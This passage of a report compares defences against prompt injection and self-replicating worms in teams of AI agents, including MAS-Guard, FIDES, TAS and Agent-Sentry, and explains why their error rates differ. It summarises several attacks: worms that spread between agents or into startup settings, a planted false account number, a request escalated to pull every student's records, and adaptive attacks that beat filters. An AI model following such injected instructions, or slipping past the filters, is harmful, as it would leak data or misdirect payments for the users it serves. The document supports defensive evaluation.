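At a threshold of 0.5, the detector worked well on most of the new data. In the phishing test, it missed about ten of 1,500 worms and raised about 20 false alarms. Catching those ten as well would have meant more than 1,200 false alarms.

Some of those misses may not matter, because Cohen and colleagues labelled an email as a worm if the assistant's input contained the hostile prompt, even if the assistant didn't copy it. An assistant that ignored the prompt would write an ordinary email, which the detector should let through.

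The false-positive rate could be higher between working agents because they often have good reasons to copy text, such as when an orchestrator forwards a subagent's report word for word. The detector also can't stop attacks that don't depend on replication, such as a false account number that only has to reach one agent.

### Later defences against self-replicating messages

*Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) describes Lee and Tiwari's proposal to label AI-written text so that other agents would not follow untrusted instructions in it. This "LLM tagging" could help an agent distinguish a user's request from another agent's output, but it is less useful within a team of agents, where the orchestrator's legitimate instructions would carry the same label as an infected agent's message.

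*Mind Viruses* (2026) found that ideas tended to die out unless they included a clear instruction to pass them on. It also tested adding a warning against such instructions to the agents' own instructions, which had a somewhat general protective effect. For one of the hostile messages, the only reworked version that could still spread passed from one agent to the next about 5% of the time. This is encouraging for filters too, because if lasting spread requires an explicit request to replicate, a filter can look for that request. Persuasion alone may still be enough to mislead one agent.

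Warnings were less effective against the worm in *AgentWorm* (2026), which writes itself into an agent's startup settings and then spreads to other agents. It targets OpenClaw, a widely used agent framework. In Matsuoka's summary of the tests, the most specific warning reduced the attack success rate only from 65% to 37%. If R fell in the same proportion, it would drop from 3 to about 1.7, still enough for an outbreak to grow. A sandbox that prevented agents from changing the host's settings reduced full-chain infections to zero, but none of the 82 public configurations in a related survey had this protection switched on.

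The same tests showed why an operator should measure a worm's spread separately from the damage it does. A filter on commands could block the worm's immediate harmful action while the agent stayed infected and passed the worm on. That agent would pass a test that counted only harmful actions, but it could still infect another agent with broader permissions.

### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

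Tests with a fixed set of attacks overstate how well a defence protects against an attacker who adapts to it. Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, examined 12 defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks and found that none was robust to strong adaptive attacks. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against the defences that did best in fixed tests, including PIGuard.

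A defence can also look better than it is when the underlying model already resists the attacks, which may have happened in the prompt-injection tests of Claude Code's auto mode. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that its fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence.

An adaptive test that finds no successful attack does not prove that a filter is safe, because the simulated attacker may have been too weak. *RAISED* (2026) tested an adaptive attack that made no progress because it received no useful feedback. The paper does not count this as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to fixed attacks.

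Narrow checks can hold up better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations with more than 20,000 attacks from an adaptive attacker trying to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A check in ordinary program code, which inspected each response before delivery, allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Secrets are unusually easy to filter for, because the operator can know in advance exactly what to block.

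## How existing filters compare in tests

In *MAS-Guard*, Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026) tested eight existing defences and one of their own, also called MAS-Guard, on the same tasks with the same agents. They had a stake in the result and decided how to set up the competing defences.

### Six test sets

The comparison uses 6,615 attacks and 1,850 harmless tasks from six test sets.

| Test set | Agents | Attacks | Harmless tasks | An attack succeeds if |
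|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACIArena | Team | 1,000 | 99 | The test set's own checker finds that it reached its goal |
| TAMAS | Team | 355 | 355 | The attacker's chosen tool runs, or an LLM judge finds success |
| AgentLeak | Team | 666 | 334 | Sensitive data appears in any of four channels |
| OmniLeak | Team | 1,000 | 500 | Data leaks, scored from 0 to 1 by severity |
| OverThink | Single | 2,324 | 332 | The agent spends at least twice as much text on reasoning |
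| ASB | Single | 1,270 | 230 | The malicious tool runs |

*ACIArena* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) is especially relevant to message filters because its attacks spread from one agent to the rest of a team. It used an automated search to write these attacks, with an LLM judge repeatedly selecting the versions that did the most harm while still resembling ordinary prompts. This resemblance should make them harder for a filter to spot.

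But 54% of the attacks target single agents, which exchange no messages with other agents. OverThink alone accounts for 35%. The overall attack success rate therefore depends heavily on attacks that a filter between agents would never inspect.

### Where MAS-Guard checks

MAS-Guard checks activity inside each agent and messages between agents. Inside an agent, LLM judges look for prompt injections in user messages and tool results, and for tool calls the user did not ask for. Between agents, MAS-Guard compares each message with the sender's and recipient's "charters", which describe each agent's role and the formats and topics it may send or receive. Ordinary code checks the format and whether the two agents may communicate, while a language model checks the topic.

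In the freezer firm, a charter could forbid the research agent from reporting changes to bank accounts. The topic check could then block the false account number without needing to recognise it as an attack, but it would also block a genuine change.

Each check returns yes or no with a reason, so MAS-Guard has no risk score and no threshold to adjust. When a check finds a violation, MAS-Guard can block the message, pause it until a person approves it, or send the agent feedback so that it can correct itself. If several checks find violations, MAS-Guard applies the strictest response. In the tests, it let an event proceed if the checks took longer than 45 seconds.

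Kachuee and colleagues tuned the judges' prompts on 2,200 examples from other datasets and aimed for a false-positive rate of at most 1%. They report attack success and task completion for the six test sets, but no error rates for individual messages.

### Settings for the other defences

| Defence | What it inspects | How it responds |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaFirewall | Incoming text, the agent's behaviour and code | Blocks if its injection detector gives a score of 0.9 or more, or another check finds a problem |
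| ToolSafe | Tool calls, user inputs and tool results | Blocks at a risk rating of 0.5 or more |
| ACI-Sentinel | Each agent's output | Keeps only passages relevant to the original request |
| AgentDoG and AgentDoG-1.5 | Tool calls and agents' responses, with the earlier steps | Block anything they label unsafe |
| Delimiter | User inputs and retrieved text | Marks the text as untrusted data |
| Sandwich | User inputs and retrieved text | Adds a reminder of the task |
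| FIDES | Tool results and other agents' output | Hides the text from the agent that plans the work |

LlamaFirewall's threshold of 0.9 and ToolSafe's of 0.5 are on different scales, so they can't be compared to judge which defence is stricter. Kachuee and colleagues did not vary either threshold, and LlamaFirewall might have caught more attacks with a lower one. They also set LlamaFirewall to fail open if one of its scanners produced an error, so a technical fault could let an attack through and be counted as a miss.

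The defences did not inspect text outside their scope. ToolSafe, for example, specialises in tool calls, so its results are weak evidence of how well the same model would judge messages between agents.

### What the comparison found

The table shows results for agents running on GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model. The middle column covers only the four test sets with teams of agents and weights each set by its number of attacks, as the overall figure does.

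| Defence | Attack success, all six sets | Attack success, teams only | Harmless work completed, all six sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 14.0% | 50.0% |
| MAS-Guard | 4.8% | 5.0% | 48.4% |
| FIDES | 8.2% | 1.4% | 43.3% |
| Delimiter | 9.0% | 12.7% | 45.1% |
| ToolSafe | 10.6% | 10.6% | 40.5% |
| AgentDoG | 13.0% | 12.8% | 25.5% |
| AgentDoG-1.5 | 19.1% | 11.9% | 37.7% |
| LlamaFirewall | 22.1% | 12.9% | 48.5% |
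| Sandwich | 26.3% | 10.7% | 50.1% |
| ACI-Sentinel | 27.8% | 13.6% | 47.2% |

MAS-Guard had the lowest overall attack success rate with each of the three models in the study. It lowered the rate from 30.6% to 4.2% with Muse Glimmer 30B, a Meta model, and from 30.9% to 8.8% with Grok 4.3. The share of harmless work completed fell by 0.5 and 0.6 percentage points, respectively.

On teams of agents, however, FIDES stopped more attacks than MAS-Guard with every model. With GPT-5.6 Terra, it also preserved almost as much harmless work on those four sets (40.4% against 41.0%). With Grok 4.3, attacks succeeded 4.0% of the time under FIDES and 13.6% under MAS-Guard, but agents completed only 44% of the harmless work under FIDES, compared with 53% under MAS-Guard.

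FIDES stores untrusted text separately and gives the planning agent a reference to it, rather than scoring messages or holding them back. The agent can pass the reference to a tool, and a program replaces the reference with the text when the tool runs. This would keep a hidden instruction in the freezer report away from the orchestrator, but it might not stop the false payment, because the orchestrator could pass the account number to the payment tool without reading it.

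### Which checks stopped attacks on teams

Kachuee and colleagues also tested MAS-Guard with parts switched off. On the four test sets with teams of agents, topic checks alone reduced attack success from 14.0% to about 5.5%, while the judges inside each agent, used alone, reduced it to 10.8%. For single agents, the judges worked better than topic checks. On ASB, the judges alone cut attack success from 44.6% to 15.0%, while topic checks alone cut it to 36.6%.

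One attack from TAMAS shows why the topic checks helped. An attacker claims to be a director of online learning and turns a request about one student's quiz into a request for every student's records. The agent's own judges let the expanded request through, but the topic check blocked it because it went beyond what the agent had permission to request.

The result is good evidence that checking content between agents can help, but MAS-Guard had unusually detailed rules. An AI programming agent wrote the charters from each test set's documentation and from sample tasks not in the final test. For AgentLeak, the charter also listed which data each task could and could not share. A firm would need similarly precise permissions to expect a similar result. Even with these rules, the topic check blocked one harmless AgentLeak request that contained only permitted data.

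### What task completion can hide

MAS-Guard's loss of 1.6 points with GPT-5.6 Terra is about 30 of the 1,850 harmless tasks. Kachuee and colleagues count a defence as preserving work if its completion rate is at or above the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for agents without a defence. For ACIArena, which has only 99 harmless tasks, that interval extends 8.8 points below the measured rate, so a defence could lose eight points there and still pass.

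With no defence, the agents also failed about half of the harmless tasks. A filter that wrongly stopped 10% of tasks at random would therefore lower the completion rate by only about five points, from 50% to 45%, because the agents would have failed half of the stopped tasks anyway.

Some completion scores would miss a false block. In one harmless OmniLeak task, a database agent had to send the names of five departments to an agent that would email them. AgentDoG-1.5 blocked the message, and the other agent sent an email saying that the data was unavailable. OmniLeak correctly counts this as a failure. TAMAS and ASB measure the share of required tools that run, so a similar email could count as a success in those tests.

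Kachuee and colleagues measured task completion only in runs without attacks. In one ASB attack, the user's message contained both a legitimate research request and an injected command. MAS-Guard blocked the whole message, which stopped the attack but also left the research undone.

### ACI-Sentinel in two tests

ACI-Sentinel did far better in its own developers' tests than in the MAS-Guard comparison. An and colleagues report that it reduced the success rate of hijacking attacks on AutoGen, a framework for teams of agents, from 92.8% to 8.1%. In the MAS-Guard comparison, it reduced attack success on ACIArena only from 24.0% to 22.5% with GPT-5.6 Terra, and from 58.1% to 39.5% with Grok 4.3.

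The two results do not contradict each other, because Kachuee and colleagues used newer models, included other frameworks and types of attack, and wrote their own version of the filter. One of their examples also shows a weakness in the filter's design. A compromised agent added a real person's name to a program as a copyright notice, and ACI-Sentinel kept the program with the name in it because the program was relevant to the request.

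### The "Tail-risk-aware" table

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also tested its own defence, TAS, against several others. TAS judges an agent's steps, mainly its tool calls, and does not inspect messages between agents. It gives each task a risk budget of 20 and estimates how bad the worst likely outcomes of the next step would be. If the estimate exceeds the remaining budget, TAS rejects the step and asks the agent for another. A tool call that passes early in a task can therefore be rejected later, after other risky steps have used up part of the budget.

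Under TAS's rules, a low-risk call that only reads data has a base cost of 0.4. A critical call that sends data to an outside address has a base cost of at least 12 × 1.8 × 1.8, or about 39. TAS then adjusts these values based on a language model's assessment.

The table shows the error rates Pan and colleagues report for AgentDojo, with agents running on GPT-4o. The last column compares task completion under each defence with the 56.7% achieved without one.

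| Defence | Reported false-positive rate | Reported false-negative rate | Change in tasks completed, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3% | 47.5% | – |
| TAS | 36.7% | 3.9% | +6.6 |
| Progent | 37.3% | 46.5% | +6.0 |
| Firewalls | 47.2% | 12.7% | −4.0 |
| GuardAgent | 65.1% | 5.0% | −21.8 |
| DRIFT | 69.4% | 15.8% | −26.1 |
| Sentinel | 89.8% | 5.0% | −46.6 |

An agent with no defence flags nothing, so the table's no-defence row should show a false-positive rate of zero and a false-negative rate of 100%. It doesn't. In every row, the reported false-positive rate equals 100% minus the task completion rate given elsewhere in the paper, and the reported false-negative rate equals the attack success rate. The false-positive column therefore includes tasks that GPT-4o failed by itself, and the false-negative column leaves out missed attacks that failed for other reasons.

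The change in completed tasks is a better guide than the false-positive rate to how much each defence disrupts work. Sentinel does badly on both measures, but Firewalls looks much less disruptive by completed tasks than by its false-positive rate of 47%. The gains for TAS and Progent may be due to chance or to differences in how the agents ran.

"Sentinel" in this table is AgentSentinel, a defence for agents that operate computers, not ACI-Sentinel or the Sentinel Agents that Gosmar and Dahl designed to monitor messages. AgentSentinel's results vary greatly between tests. In the table, 5% of attacks succeeded against it, but when Pan and colleagues followed its developers' original test procedure with GPT-4o, it stopped only 22% of indirect prompt injections.

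### One name, several measures

Papers use the term "false-positive rate" for different things.

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) describes a filter for tool calls that uses two thresholds. A trained classifier estimates the probability that a call is malicious. The filter allows calls below 0.33 and blocks those at 0.66 or above. For calls in between, it compares details such as account numbers with a list of known values, and an LLM judge decides any case that remains unclear. Sequeira and Iqbal replayed recorded runs through the filter and counted a harmless run as a false positive if the filter blocked any action in it.

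*When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) counts benign agents that a detector wrongly labels malicious, and compares its own detector with earlier ones, including G-Safeguard.

| Source and filter | What counts as a false positive | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gosmar and Dahl, Gemma | A flagged legitimate message | 11.4% |
| Sequeira and Iqbal, Agent-Sentry | A harmless run with a blocked action | 3.6% |
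| *When Agents Go Rogue*, G-Safeguard | A sound agent labelled malicious | 20% or 45% |
| Pan and colleagues, TAS | A task that the agent fails for any reason | 36.7% |

Agent-Sentry's reported false alarm rate is a tenth of TAS's, but the two rates are not directly comparable. Sequeira and Iqbal's harmless runs include only tasks that the agent completed, while the TAS figure also includes ordinary failures.

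False-negative rates can differ in the same way. Sequeira and Iqbal count only attacks that succeeded without a defence, while Pan and colleagues count every attempt. If half of all attempts fail even without a defence, a filter that misses 10% of the rest has a false-negative rate of 10% by Sequeira and Iqbal's method but 5% by Pan and colleagues'.

A filter's accuracy also depends on how the team is organized and what the filter checks. In synchronous teams, where agents act in rounds, G-Safeguard had a false-positive rate of 20% and a recall of 82%. In asynchronous teams, where agents do not wait for one another, its false-positive rate was 45% and its recall was 55%. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Llama Guard's false-positive rate was 2.7% when it checked what an agent perceived and 18.4% when it checked the agent's plans.

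### Test data and developers' choices

Attacks make up 39% of the runs in Sequeira and Iqbal's larger test set and 81% in their smaller one, so precision measured on either set would not apply to ordinary traffic.

A language model also wrote the user tasks in the larger set. Sequeira and Iqbal kept only tasks that the agent could complete, which removes broken examples but may also remove the confusing requests that cause false alarms in real work. In other tests, a language model decides whether an attack succeeded, so its mistakes affect the results.

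Developers can unintentionally favour their own method because they know its settings best. They may also measure success with the same tool that the method uses. Pan and colleagues, for instance, compared how well different defences avoided rare but very risky steps. They measured risk with the scorer that TAS uses to decide what to reject, which gave TAS an advantage.

Independent tests would help, but they are expensive. Kachuee and colleagues estimate that their main comparison cost about $14,000 in computing, and the whole project about $80,000.

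### How a ranking can reverse

Which of two filters is better can depend on the threshold and the base rate, even when both have accurate figures for the same messages. Suppose the freezer firm compares two hypothetical filters, A and B. A missed attack does as much harm as 90 false holds, so the total harm for 10,000 messages is 90 times the number of missed attacks plus the number of false holds.

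| Filter and threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Harm if 2% are attacks | Harm if 0.1% are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at 0.5 | 90% | 10% | 2,780 | 1,089 |
| B at 0.5 | 70% | 2% | 5,596 | 470 |
| B at 0.3 | 92% | 6% | 2,028 | 671 |

If both filters use a threshold of 0.5 and 2% of messages are attacks, filter A misses 20 attacks and wrongly holds 980 messages, while filter B misses 60 and wrongly holds 196. At that rate, A does half as much harm as B. If only 0.1% of messages are attacks, B does less than half as much harm as A. The two filters do equal harm when about 0.44% of messages are attacks.

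Lowering B's threshold to 0.3 also reverses the ranking at a base rate of 2%, because B then has higher recall and a lower false-positive rate than A. Using the same threshold for both filters made B look worse because it tends to give lower scores, as happened with Qwen3 in Gosmar and Dahl's test.

### What a test report should include

*GridAnchor* (2026), a study of agents that manage a power network, reports some details that other tests leave out. Its main measure ranks individual messages from three agents together, after converting their scores to a common scale. It also reports recall at a fixed false-positive rate of 1%, which is fairer than using one threshold for every detector. Its confidence intervals treat each test day as one observation, because repeated runs on the same days are not independent.

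A firm that wants to apply published results to its own agents needs at least the following information.

| The report should state | A reader needs this to |
|---|---|
| What the filter inspects, and what context it receives | Tell whether the result applies to messages between agents |
| What counts as one case: a message, tool call, agent or task | Compare error rates that measure the same thing |
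| The threshold, and the data used to choose it | Reproduce the setting and check that it was not fitted to the test |
| The numbers of caught attacks, missed attacks, false alarms and correct deliveries | Calculate both error rates and their uncertainty, and apply another base rate |
| Where the messages and labels came from, and how often people agreed with the labels | Judge how closely the test resembles real traffic |
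| What happens after a flag, an error or a timeout | Separate the filter's accuracy from the effect of the response |
| Tasks completed with and without the filter, both with and without attacks | Estimate how much legitimate work the filter disrupts |
| Delay and cost per message | Decide whether the filter can hold messages before delivery |
| Who ran the test, and whether attackers could adapt to the filter | Judge how far to trust the result |
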